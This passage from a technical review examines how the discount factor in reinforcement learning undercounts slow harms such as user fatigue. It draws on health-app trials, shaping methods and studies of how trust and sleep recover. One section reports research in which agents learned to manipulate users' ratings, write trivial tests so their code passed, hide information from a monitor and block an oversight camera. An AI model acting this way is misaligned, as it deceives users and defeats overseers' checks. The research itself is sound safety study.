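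Amit and colleagues found that a lower gamma helped more when the state changed slowly, which seems to favor short horizons for slow processes. Their data were two runs of 50 steps, and a slowly changing process visits fewer states in that time, so the estimates were noisier. The test measured how accurately the agent valued a fixed policy, not whether it chose the right action. It shows that slow variables make long-horizon values hard to estimate, but lowering gamma in response also removes more of the harm from the total.

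Limited observation raises a similar difficulty. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states each, then merged states until the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. An agent that could not distinguish any states lost nothing by using gamma = 0. This might seem to justify short horizons for apps, which can rarely observe users' annoyance.

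But their merged model assumes that the agent is equally likely to be in any of the states it can't tell apart, whatever it did before. For the walking assistant, this means that average annoyance in the model stays the same however many prompts the user receives. The model's best policy is therefore to send one every morning, which raises the real user's annoyance to 20 units. Lefebvre and Durand also trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a cart, at five values of gamma and three levels of sensor noise. The largest gamma, 0.98, did best with clean sensors, but a shorter horizon could do better with moderate noise. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task. The pole falls soon after a mistake, so this test provides little evidence about slow harms.

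### Stable training without a short-sighted objective

If a short horizon helps mainly by stabilizing learning, the agent may be able to get that benefit without a short-sighted objective. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) trains four value networks on the same experience, with horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its internal features to the one with the next longer horizon, but errors in the longer-horizon network never alter the shorter-horizon one. Only the 100-step network guides behaviour, so the objective keeps its gamma of 0.99.

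The method beat a strong baseline on 40 of 57 Atari games and in 465 of 720 matched runs on simulated robots, although on the robots it trailed the baseline for the first half of training. On a scale where 1 is human performance, it raised the average final Atari score from 0.93 to 1.06. Setting all four networks to gamma = 0.99 lost a little under half of that gain, so the shorter horizons contributed to it. Che and colleagues did not try behaviour horizons above 100 steps, but counting 90 percent of a harm with a recovery time of 100 steps requires a horizon of about 900 steps.

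A designer could also change the shape of the discounting. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) develop methods for general discount functions in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, including hyperbolic ones, whose weights fall quickly at first and slowly later. The weight 1 / (1 + 0.1 · t) starts out much like gamma = 0.9, but it counts 20 percent of a harm with a recovery time of 100 steps, while gamma = 0.9 counts 8 percent. The best policy then depends on the time as well as the state, as it does with separate discount factors, and Moghimi and colleagues compute such policies.

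### Far-sighted agents gain more from influencing people

The counted share applies to slow gains as well as slow harms, and some slow gains come from manipulation. Suppose the walking assistant earns reward from user ratings and could nudge its user into rating more generously. The nudge reduces reward by 1 today and brings extra ratings worth 2 in total, with a recovery time of 100 steps. An agent with a horizon of 10 values those extra ratings at only 0.17, so it does not nudge the user. With a horizon of 1,000, it values them at 1.82, which is more than the reward it loses, so it does. A robot could similarly influence how much its partner trusts it. A designer who lengthens the horizon to protect users from slow harm may therefore also give the agent a reason to manipulate them.

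Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that removes this incentive. Each action receives its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Training maximises the sum for that one action, as if gamma were 0. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

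Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state, reward and approval. They compared the two kinds of training in three settings:

- A language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that passing them was trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote much better code.
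- A language model rewrote loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor looked for mentions of nationality, which affected how the loans performed. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in the rewritten text. MONA did not.
- In a small grid world, an agent earned reward for moving a block, and a camera was supposed to stop it at one. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and score twice, while the MONA agent scored once.

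Even noisy approval could work well. But when the approval depended on actual outcomes, the multi-step tricks could return despite the short horizon.

The method does not prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering a user in one reply, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. It also loses good strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

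None of their settings involved a harm that heals slowly. At gamma = 0 the counted share of such a harm is zero, so the agent counts it only if the approval includes it. If the overseer of the walking assistant approves every prompt that gets the user out of the door, the agent gives annoyance no weight. The overseer can charge for the annoyance up front by subtracting from each approval the weeks of annoyance that the prompt will cause.

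### Adding long-run value to the reward

When harm is linear, the exact charge for an action is b / (1 - a) times the cost weight, which is 2 for a prompt from the walking assistant. The charge depends only on the action, so the app can apply it without observing how annoyed the user is. For harms without a simple formula, the designer can use an estimate of long-run value instead.

Let gamma_long be the discount factor that reflects the designer's real goal, and gamma_low the one that makes learning manageable. Write V(s) for the best achievable value of state s at gamma_long, and s' for the next state. By definition, V(s) is the highest value, over all actions, of the expected

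r + gamma_long · V(s').

Splitting the last term in two gives

r + (gamma_long - gamma_low) · V(s') + gamma_low · V(s').

This is the Bellman equation for a problem with discount factor gamma_low and reward r plus the middle term. The equation has only one solution, so V is also the value function of this problem, and the best policy is the same as before. An agent with a short horizon can therefore behave exactly like a far-sighted one if it is given V. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan developed this approach in 2021 as heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, where the heuristic is an estimate of V.

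For the walking assistant with no long-run discounting, each unit of annoyance reduces total reward by 2 before it fades, so V is -2 · h plus terms that don't depend on annoyance. The designer can leave those terms out, since they add the same amount whatever the agent does. At gamma_low = 0.9, the ongoing penalty from a prompt accounts for 0.62 and the added term for 1.38, for a total of 2. At gamma_low = 0, the added term supplies the full 2 and is the same as the up-front charge.

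Rathnam and colleagues derive the same decomposition for a fixed policy, in which the full return equals the low-gamma return plus a weighted sum of the long-run values of later states. Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, use a related identity to train agents on objectives that give more weight to later steps. The values they add to the reward come from the agent's current policy, so the reward changes whenever the policy does. They acknowledge that the algorithm can get stuck in a loop of poor policies.

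Continually updating the harm estimate from the agent's own results also makes the added reward depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step tricks return under that condition. A designer who worries about manipulation should estimate the harm from earlier data or a separate trial, then keep the estimate fixed during training.

### When the estimate is wrong

A small error in the fraction a can change the charge a lot. Using 0.97 when the true value is 0.95 raises the charge by two thirds, and using 0.99 when the true value is 0.98 doubles it. The more slowly the harm fades, the more precisely the designer has to measure a.

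Keeping a moderate horizon alongside the estimate reduces the effect of errors in the estimate, because the running cost already covers part of the total harm. With gamma_low = 0.9, the walking assistant correctly stays silent as long as the estimate is at least 28 percent of its true value, compared with 50 percent at gamma_low = 0. Overestimates can make the assistant withhold worthwhile prompts. If the total harm of a prompt were 0.8, sending it would be worthwhile, but an estimate 36 percent too high would stop the prompts at gamma_low = 0.9, and one 25 percent too high would stop them at gamma_low = 0.

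The estimate can also rest on wrong assumptions about what the app will do later. This makes no difference in the linear model, but it does when annoyance becomes more costly as it builds up. Take the quadratic cost from the earlier example, with a best steady level of 5 units, and suppose the designer estimates future harm as if the prompts stopped after today. The estimate is then too low, because later prompts will keep annoyance high and make today's contribution more costly. The results are still much better than with no estimate:

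| Agent | Steady annoyance | Long-run payoff per day |
|---|---|---|
| gamma = 0.9, running cost only | 16 | -0.49 |
| gamma = 0, with the faulty estimate | 9.8 | 0.01 |
| gamma = 0.9, running cost and faulty estimate | 7.5 | 0.09 |
| Best policy | 5 | 0.125 |

If the estimate of V is wrong by at most e in any state, the agent's valuation of each action is wrong by at most (1 - H_low / H_long) · e, where H_low and H_long are the two horizons. For horizons of 10 and 100, this is 0.9 · e. The error can make the value of a bad action too high and that of a good one too low, so a single choice can lose up to 1.8 · e. An agent that makes such a mistake at every step can lose up to 180 · e over the long horizon. An estimate that leaves out a harm is wrong in the same way every time, so it is more dangerous than a noisy one that is right on average.

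### Why potential-based shaping cannot repair a low gamma

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, and the safest known way of doing so is useless here. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can choose any function Phi of the state, called a potential, and add

gamma · Phi(s') - Phi(s)

to the reward at each step without changing which policy is optimal. The proof takes a few lines. Over a run through states s0, s1, s2 and so on, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

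[gamma · Phi(s1) - Phi(s0)] + gamma · [gamma · Phi(s2) - Phi(s1)] + gamma² · [gamma · Phi(s3) - Phi(s2)] + …

When the discounted shaping rewards are added up, the Phi terms for every state after s0 cancel. If Phi is bounded and gamma is below 1, only -Phi(s0) remains. This term depends on where the run starts and not on what the agent does, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. If gamma is so low that the best policy does harm, that policy is still the best one after shaping.

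Suppose the designer of the walking assistant keeps gamma at 0.9 and sets Phi to -2 · h, the true long-run harm of annoyance. A prompt to a fresh user then brings an extra penalty of 1.8 on the day the assistant sends it. The next day, as the annoyance starts to fade, the formula adds a reward of 0.29, which shrinks by 5 percent each day after that. The discounted sum of these rewards is exactly 1.8, so they cancel the penalty. The agent still sends the prompt because the benefit of 1 exceeds the discounted harm of 0.62.

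The repair works if the designer deliberately breaks the rule and puts gamma_long into the shaping formula while the agent keeps gamma_low. The extra reward is then

[gamma_low · Phi(s') - Phi(s)] + (gamma_long - gamma_low) · Phi(s').

The bracket is ordinary shaping and cancels out over the run. The rest is the term from heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, with Phi as the estimate of V. With gamma_long = 1, the penalty on the day of the prompt is 2 and the discounted offsetting rewards total only 0.62, leaving a net penalty of 1.38 on top of the ongoing one. Farquhar and colleagues describe their approval score as "a kind of reward shaping", but it can't be potential-based, because at gamma = 0 potential-based shaping adds only -Phi(s), which is the same for every action.

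## Health-app trials and the simulators built from them

The designers of several health apps had to choose how far ahead an algorithm should plan when its prompts may tire people out. Most of their evidence comes from simulators fitted to small trials, because running a separate trial for every candidate gamma would take years. The trials show how the chosen algorithms behaved with real users, but they did not assign users to different horizons.

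### How HeartSteps puts a price on a prompt

HeartSteps began with a six-week trial of 37 healthy but sedentary adults. Five times a day, the app had a 0.3 probability of sending an activity suggestion. Researchers call this a *micro-randomised trial* because it randomises each decision instead of assigning each person to a group once. Some suggestions encouraged a walk of about ten minutes and others a break from sitting, according to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*. Liao and colleagues found that when users had recently received many suggestions, the next one seemed to help less and later activity was lower.

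The second version, HeartSteps V2, lets a learning algorithm decide. A plain bandit would favour sending a suggestion whenever it expects more steps over the next half-hour. HeartSteps V2 requires the expected gain to exceed a threshold:

threshold = gamma · (future value after silence - future value after a suggestion).

The algorithm estimates these future values with a deliberately crude model. In this model, a suggestion can affect later activity only through the dosage variable, the count of recent messages that shrinks by 5 percent at each decision. The user's location, the weather and everything else vary at random and are unaffected by the app. Each night the algorithm refits the model to the user's data and blends the result with an estimate from the first trial. It then sends suggestions at random, with a higher probability when the gain is more likely to exceed the threshold. The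 probability of sending stays between 0.1 and 0.8 so that the algorithm keeps learning and researchers can analyse the data.

Liao and colleagues chose gamma using a simulator built from the first trial's data. They split the 37 participants into three groups and ran the search three times, each time on two of the groups. In each search, they tested every candidate gamma in simulated 90-day trials, 96 for each participant, and picked the one with the highest total undiscounted reward, which was 0.9 all three times. This is the right kind of test for a discount factor because it measures every horizon against the same long-run goal.

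With five decisions a day, a gamma of 0.9 gives a horizon of two days, while the dosage variable has a recovery time of four. If each unit of dosage lowers later activity by the same amount, the candidates count these shares of the harm:

| Gamma | Horizon in days | Counted share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 49% |

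### Why a two-day horizon could win

The agent with gamma = 0.9 collected the most reward over 90 days even though it ignores more than two thirds of the later harm, partly because undercounting changes only some of its decisions. It misjudges a suggestion only when the immediate benefit is between 31 and 100 percent of the later loss. The limits on the sending probability also reduce the effect of any mistake, since even a perfect planner has to send a suggestion at one in ten available decisions.

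Another likely reason is noise, the usual argument for short horizons. The algorithm learns about each user from at most 450 decisions, and step counts vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the app. Calculating the threshold multiplies any error in the estimated effect of one unit of dosage by 6.2 at gamma = 0.9, by 9.7 at gamma = 0.95, and by 20 without discounting.

The search also had limits that favoured short horizons. Its highest candidate gamma was 0.95, so it did not test 0.98 or 0.99. More importantly, the simulator used the same dosage variable as the algorithm, with the same 5 percent fade. It included no harm from prompts with a recovery time longer than four days, so a longer horizon could not have increased reward by avoiding such harm.

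The four-day recovery time is a rough choice. Liao and colleagues tried several fade rates on the first trial's data and found that dosage significantly affected how well suggestions worked when the fade was fairly slow. The same trial gave strong evidence that suggestions worked less well the longer people had been in the study. Dosage settles near a steady level within about two weeks, so it can't explain a decline that continues for longer. Such a decline could be a slower kind of fatigue, which the simulator left out, or a loss of novelty that sending fewer prompts would not prevent.

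When tested on participants held out from each search, the algorithm earned more simulated reward than a standard bandit for 29 of the 37. The average gain was about 30 units over 450 decisions. Because the reward is the logarithm of the step count, this is roughly 7 percent more steps in the half-hour after each decision.

Not all of this can be attributed to the longer horizon, because the two algorithms also differed in how they modelled activity without a suggestion. HeartSteps, unlike the bandit, used action-centering, which protects the estimated benefit of a suggestion from errors in that part of the model. The search over gamma gives a cleaner comparison, because at gamma = 0 the threshold is zero and HeartSteps becomes a bandit that still has action-centering. That version did worse than the one with gamma = 0.9 in all three searches, though Liao and colleagues do not report by how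 much.

### What happened with real users

The pilot of HeartSteps V2 began in June 2019. Seven of the first eight participants walked more after the app started sending suggestions than in their first week, when they only wore a tracker. The average increase was 125 steps in the half-hour after each decision time. The pilot had no comparison group, and the app had other features, so the increase is weak evidence of the learning algorithm's effect.

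Two of the eight are more informative. One participant did not respond to suggestions, and the algorithm's estimate of their benefit fell below zero. The algorithm still sent them with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, which Liao and colleagues thought was probably too often for a three-month study. The other participant responded strongly at first. The response began to weaken around 10 July, but the probability of sending did not really start to fall until 16 July.

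Liao and colleagues blamed this six-day lag on the estimate of future value, which was lowering the probability of sending by less than they wanted. Discounting could be part of the reason, as the threshold would be about three times as high if it included the full harm. But slow learning would produce much the same lag. The algorithm updates only once a night and blends the new estimate with the one from the first trial, so a few days of weaker responses may not move the threshold much.

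The full trial used a revised algorithm. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 91 users, who spent a week with only the tracker and a week receiving random suggestions before the algorithm took over. The new rule keeps the probability of sending at 0.2 unless the gain is more likely than not to exceed the threshold, and raises it to 0.8 only when the estimated chance of exceeding the threshold is at least 87.5 percent. For a user whose gain is as likely as not to exceed the threshold, this cuts suggestions from two or three a day to one. The revision addresses the problem of the unresponsive pilot user without changing gamma.

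Neither paper states which gamma the trial used. The 2019 design calls for repeating the search on all 37 participants, which would most likely have given 0.9 again. Ghosh and colleagues list the starting estimates, which the team had revised since 2019. These set the effect of dosage on a suggestion's benefit at zero, with wide uncertainty, and its effect on activity without a suggestion at a positive value. If the first estimate of future value used the same numbers, the algorithm started with no basis for limiting suggestions and had to learn about fatigue from each user's data.

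Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had adapted to individuals or only appeared to because of its random choices. For each user with enough good data, they measured how often the forecast advantage of sending a suggestion exceeded the threshold. Of 63 such users, 17 had forecasts above the threshold on at least 90 percent of days, and one had them on at most 10 percent. They then reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of the same users for whom suggestions had no effect. None of the runs produced as many as 17 users with forecasts above the threshold on at least 90 percent of days, so the algorithm had probably detected a real benefit for many of them.

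They used the same method to check whether the algorithm had learned to treat users differently according to their circumstances. It seemed to have learned this for location and for how regular a user's activity was at that time of day, but not for engagement with the app. They did not run this check for dosage, so it is unclear whether the algorithm handled fatigue well. A forecast that is positive nearly every day could mean that suggestions do little later harm, or that a threshold with a two-day horizon misses most of that harm.

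### A charge with one week's memory

Oralytics, the tooth-brushing app, uses a bandit with no horizon, and a cost term in the reward stands in for later harm. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* gives two reasons for using a bandit. Each user would provide data from only 140 decisions over 70 days, too few to learn how messages change the user's future state, and a simple algorithm is less likely to fail in the middle of a trial that can't be restarted.

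The reward is the number of seconds of good brushing, up to 180, minus the cost. A message has a cost in either of two situations:

- The user has been brushing well and has recently received messages at more than about half of the decision times.
- Any user has recently received messages at more than about 80 percent of them.

If both penalties apply, they are added together. "Recently" means the last 14 decisions, or one week, with more weight on the latest. The health researchers on the team chose the limits because they thought people who already brush well have less patience for reminders. The team left the sizes of the two penalties to be tuned in a simulator.

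This penalty acts more like a cap on the rate of messages than an up-front penalty equal to each message's expected harm. The first messages after a quiet week carry no penalty, even though each brings the user closer to the limit. By the paper's formula, a good brusher can receive six messages in a row, three days' worth, before the next one is penalized, and anyone else can receive ten. The penalty also doesn't lead the bandit to save messages for the moments when they would help most.

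The one-week memory works if irritation fades within days. If irritation had a recovery time of 20 days, about 70 percent of it would remain after a silent week, but the app would treat the user as fully rested.

The designers also had no data on how people react to messages, because their two earlier studies, with 32 and 13 users, recorded brushing without any messages. They therefore had to assume how much delayed harm messages cause in the simulator, and the best penalty for sending a message depends on that assumption. A large penalty only prevents useful reminders if they assume that repeated messages hardly reduce the response to later ones, but it can increase total brushing if they assume a strong effect.

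The final score in these tests includes only brushing quality, not the cost term, so annoyance matters only if it makes people brush less. HeartSteps likewise counts fatigue only as lost steps. If a user keeps walking or brushing but comes to dislike the app, that dislike doesn't affect either calculation, however long a horizon the designer chooses.

### Fitting fatigue and recovery to data

HeartSteps and Oralytics set one recovery speed in advance for everyone. The habituation model by Mintz and colleagues instead estimates from data how quickly each person tires of a message and recovers. Its learning algorithms are called ROGUE ("reducing or gaining unknown efficacy") bandits. Liao and colleagues point out that ROGUE uses the recent dose to track changes in the immediate reward, whereas HeartSteps uses it to estimate how much a suggestion could reduce later rewards.

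In a ROGUE bandit, each kind of message wears out and recovers separately. Pulick and colleagues use one engagement level for all messages, and separate the effect of being asked from the effect of doing what was asked:

engagement tomorrow = a · engagement today + effect of the request + effect of complying + noise.

More engaged patients are more likely to comply with a request. A request can tire patients even if they ignore it, and complying can either tire them further or build a habit.

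Pulick and colleagues fitted the model to data from a trial with 16 participants, which lasted up to four working weeks, to get plausible values. Each hour of the working day, an app sent either nothing, a prompt to stand up or a prompt to take a short walk. The fitted values suggest that prompts lower engagement, that walking prompts lower it more than standing ones, and that complying with a prompt raises it. Engagement seemed to persist only weakly to moderately from one hour to the next, though the estimates were quite uncertain.

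This fit can't reveal slow harm, because it assumes nothing carries over from one working day to the next. Any fatigue that lasted overnight would have been treated as noise. Pulick and colleagues then reused the hourly values for a simulated treatment with one decision a day, though they acknowledge that the effects of daily treatments may be more or less persistent. They present the trial as a way to generate plausible patients, not as a test of the model.

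A slow recovery is hard to measure even with much better data. Suppose an app could observe a user's irritation perfectly once a day, and 95 percent of it remained from one day to the next, apart from random ups and downs. After 90 days, the estimate of that 95 percent would have a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. One standard error either way gives recovery times from 12 days to almost 60.

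### A sweep of horizons that moves the target

Pulick and colleagues simulated 100 patients from the fitted model and compared several algorithms on them. Their own algorithm, UCB-BOLD, learns how a patient's engagement changes and plans ahead. Another, a bandit, learns how likely the patient is to comply but does not plan. The researchers also added a motivating message that earns no reward itself but can raise engagement, so that planning could improve results.

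One experiment varied gamma from 0 to 0.98, which gives horizons from 1 to 50 days, over a simulated two years. The bandit did well at low values, and UCB-BOLD overtook it as gamma rose. The experiment scored each algorithm by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the algorithm's policy, and calculated both values with the gamma under test. An algorithm that wears patients out can therefore score perfectly at gamma = 0, so comparing regret across gammas doesn't show that longer horizons are better.

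The sweep therefore shows that planning helps if the designer cares about the long run, but not how much a patient loses if that designer sets gamma too low. Measuring that loss would require training an agent at each gamma and scoring all of them by one fixed goal, as the HeartSteps search did. The loss might be small for these patients. If half of a change in engagement remains after each step, the recovery time is two steps, and a five-day horizon already includes two thirds of the effect.

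The other experiments give more detail about who is hurt by short-sighted choices. Pulick and colleagues tried 16 combinations of rewards and strengths of the motivating message at gamma = 0.8. They scaled regret so that choosing messages at random scored about 1. Among the half of patients each algorithm served worst, regret averaged 0.13 for UCB-BOLD and 0.40 for the bandit. Among the worst-served 5 percent, the averages were 0.30 and 0.87, so the bandit was hardly better than random choice for those patients.

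Planning made little difference for many other patients. Simple policies came close to the best possible result for 30 to 40 percent of patients, and for up to about half in some settings, because the same message was nearly always the right one. In some settings the bandit had the better median result. A trial that reported only a typical outcome could easily miss the patients it served badly.

The experiments also let UCB-BOLD fully observe the simulated patients' engagement every day, an advantage few apps have. In the real trial, Pulick and colleagues had to infer engagement. They suggest measuring it with daily self-reports, but tired users may be the first to stop filling those in.

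### Ten weeks against two

Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, come closest to testing a wrong gamma on a slow outcome. They designed the algorithm for ADAPT, a nine-month trial of the HeartSteps app with cardiac rehabilitation patients. Twice a day, Monday to Saturday, the algorithm decides whether to send an activity suggestion. It is meant to improve how people feel about being active, as measured by a weekly questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7.

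In their model, suggestions can affect the weekly score in two ways. They can increase activity and make people look forward to it, which improves that week's score. They can also make the app seem less useful, so that people open it less and skip its surveys. This lowers the score, but not until at least a week later.

ADAPT applies gamma once a week, with no discounting within the week, so a gamma of 0.9 gives a horizon of ten weeks. That is 35 times as long as the same gamma gives in HeartSteps V2, which has 35 decisions a week and would need a gamma of about 0.997 to match it.

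Liu and colleagues built their simulator from 28 participants in an earlier 12-week trial. For most measures, 90 to 98 percent of the real observations fell within the range that the simulator predicted for that person. The researchers then ran 200 simulated trials, each with 75 people over 36 weeks, in three versions of the simulator. One kept the fitted effects, one made suggestions more burdensome, and one made them more beneficial. The researchers judged every algorithm by the sum of the weekly scores.

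A weekly gamma of 0.9 performed better than 0.5 in all three versions. Liu and colleagues explain that 0.5 gives almost no weight to outcomes more than two weeks ahead, which conflicts with a 36-week goal. This is good evidence that a horizon can be too short for a real design problem. It doesn't show that the ten-week horizon implied by 0.9 is long enough, since they tried only these two values.

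But the standard algorithm at 0.9 did no better than flipping a coin at each decision. Since it beat the version with gamma = 0.5, that version probably did worse than the coin. The longer horizon removed a bias, but the agent still didn't learn anything useful. A likely reason is the shortage of data, since the algorithm learns separately for each person and has to estimate 27 coefficients from at most 36 weekly scores, some of them missing. It also starts each simulated trial with no preference between sending and not sending.

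Liu and colleagues tried three additions at gamma = 0.9. Estimating each week's overall value separately did not help, and did slight harm when suggestions had weak effects. Potential-based shaping with the app's perceived usefulness did not beat the coin either, as one might expect, since shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. Only shaping combined with *reward redistribution* did better. Redistribution uses step counts, app use and daily surveys to divide each weekly score among the 12 decisions that led to it, so the agent gets feedback on each decision instead of one number a week. The gain was small in the fitted version and in the one with extra burden, and clear only where suggestions had stronger benefits.

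The agent with gamma = 0.5 sent fewer prompts in the afternoon and no more in the morning, although an agent that undercounts slow harm would be expected to send too many. Slow benefits may explain this. In the simulator, people who feel better about exercise one week tend to be more active the next, which improves their feelings again. A two-week horizon cuts off much of that gain as well. The successful version moved suggestions from the afternoon to the morning, so timing seems to have mattered more here than sending fewer.

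None of the three versions resembles the walking assistant, for which sending no suggestions is the best policy. Even with the extra burden, suggestions had a positive effect on average, of a size that statisticians conventionally call small. The burden also fades fairly quickly. In the algorithm's formula for estimating how useful a person finds the app, last week's estimate has a weight of only 0.12. The share of daily surveys the person completed has a weight of 0.9, so a bad impression lasts mainly if it changes what people do.

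Burden may well last longer in real users than in the simulator, because the simulator leaves out the people most likely to have felt it. Liu and colleagues started with 43 participants who completed the 12 weeks, so anyone who quit was already missing. They then excluded eight who provided too little tracker or survey data, and seven whose feelings about exercise were so positive that they had little room to improve. The remaining 28 would not have included anyone who stopped wearing the tracker or answering surveys because of the prompts.

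Liu and colleagues chose a weekly gamma of 0.9 for the real trial, together with shaping and reward redistribution. The trial was due to begin in autumn 2026 with 150 patients, about half of whom would receive suggestions from the learning algorithm. The algorithm would use the same gamma for all of them, so the trial will not compare a ten-week horizon with a longer one.

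## How fast trust and fatigue recover in people

The health-app designers mostly assumed a recovery speed, or fitted one to data that could not reveal slow recovery. Laboratory experiments measure recovery more directly by disrupting people's trust or sleep and then tracking them afterward. Their results suggest that trust in a machine can recover within minutes, while some effects of lost sleep last more than a week. But few of these experiments ran long enough to detect a small remaining effect that fades slowly.

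### Trust after a failure

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Halfway through, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds. Half of the players were told only that it was busy, and the others were told that it had to help someone leave the building first. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at the refusal and whenever a fire went out. Trust fell from about 8 to 4.3 in the first group and 4.7 in the second. Four ratings later, it had risen to 6.2 in the first group and 7.9 in the second.

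About half of the loss therefore remained in the group without the explanation, and almost none in the group with it. If trust recovers at a constant rate, as in the harm model, and the ratings were evenly spaced, the recovery time was about 13 minutes without the explanation and 3 minutes with it. These figures are rough because each group had only 19 players. The explanation barely reduced the initial drop, so nearly all of its benefit came from faster recovery, which a model with one fixed recovery time can't represent.

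Recovery also looked less complete on a longer questionnaire. Between the start and end of the session, the average score fell from 70.6 to 64.2 without the explanation and from 72.2 to 66.4 with it. Only the first decline was statistically significant, but the two were nearly the same size.

Trust recovers on a similar time-scale in driving experiments. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people watch videos in a simulated self-driving car. On one 15-minute drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by 31 percent on average when this happened early in the drive and by 35 percent when it happened late. In the early group, trust recovered fully by the end of the drive, about ten minutes after the second swerve. The late group had only about three minutes left, too little to show the same recovery. Ebinger and colleagues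 suspect that an earlier study made the mistake of comparing early and late failures without allowing enough time after the late ones.

In both experiments the machine worked properly again after the failure, so the results can't separate the effect of time from the effect of new good experiences. The difference matters for the walking assistant because staying silent gives annoyance time to fade, but the user gets no new reason to trust the app.

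The harm model also assumes that each failure adds the same amount of harm, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that made a mistake in the second, fourth and sixth. Trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first mistake, but was still near 5.69 after the third. Participants did not rate their trust after the third and fifth puzzles, so we can't tell whether later mistakes did less damage or the puzzles without mistakes restored trust.

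Willingness to use the robot again may follow a different pattern. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90 percent of users were willing to try again after one failure, but only 63 percent after two. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust unexpectedly fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after the robot failed.

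Ratings and behaviour can also recover at different speeds. The drivers in the simulator watched the road more when the car swerved and went back to their videos almost as soon as the swerving stopped, but their trust took longer to recover. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for a helpful one. The unhelpful assistant still persuaded them in 61 percent of the final trials in which they disagreed with it. Measuring trust only by whether people followed the advice would have missed much of the loss.

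The firefighting, driving and puzzle experiments each lasted one session, so they can't show whether a user is still a little wary the following week. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite longer studies. In one, trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. In another, logistics staff came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions. These results are about getting used to a system, so they don't give a recovery time for a single serious failure.

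### Sleep loss and training

In *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods*, Ochab, Szwed and colleagues (2021) asked young adults to sleep 30 percent less than they needed for ten days and then as much as they liked for seven. Average sleep fell from about 7.6 hours a night to 5.3 and then returned to 7.6. In the 13 people whose test results they analysed, average reaction time and self-rated sleepiness returned to their original levels during the recovery week. Accuracy and the measures of brain activity and daily movement did not fully recover.

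One period of short sleep causes several harms with different recovery times. *Neural Consequences of Chronic Short Sleep* reports that after a week of short nights, performance on a visual-motor task returned to normal after two nights of recovery sleep, but vigilance was still impaired after three. The studies of vigilance ended before it fully recovered, so they give only a lower limit on its recovery time.

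People also tend to feel recovered before they are. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* (Guzzetti and Banks, 2022) describes a two-week experiment in which sleepiness ratings largely levelled off after two or three days of short sleep while performance kept getting worse. An app that asks users how tired they are could therefore underestimate both the harm and how long they take to recover.

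The table converts these results into steps for agents that act once a minute or once a day. For trust, it uses the 13 minutes estimated for an unexplained refusal. For sleep, it uses a recovery time of about ten days, based on the assumption that half of an impairment remains after the seven recovery days. Ochab and colleagues did not measure that fraction, so the second row is only an illustration.

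| Harm | Recovery time, one step a minute | Counted share at gamma = 0.99 | Recovery time, one step a day | Counted share at gamma = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost trust | 13 steps | 88% | less than one step | discounting hardly matters |
| Impairment from short sleep | about 14,500 steps | 0.7% | about 10 steps | about 90% |

An agent that acts every minute would need a gamma of about 0.999992 to count 90 percent of the sleep impairment. A scheduling assistant that acts this often could learn to avoid annoying its user this afternoon while giving almost no weight to the effects of keeping them up late all week.

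A single recovery time may not be enough to model sleep either. Guzzetti and Banks describe a preliminary study in which people had five short nights, one long recovery night and then another short night. The last short night impaired vigilance nearly twice as much as the first. In the linear harm model, both nights would add the same amount of harm. The review also describes people who slept ten hours a night for a week before a week of short sleep. They did better during the short week and recovered faster afterwards than people who had slept seven hours, so recovery time depended on earlier sleep.

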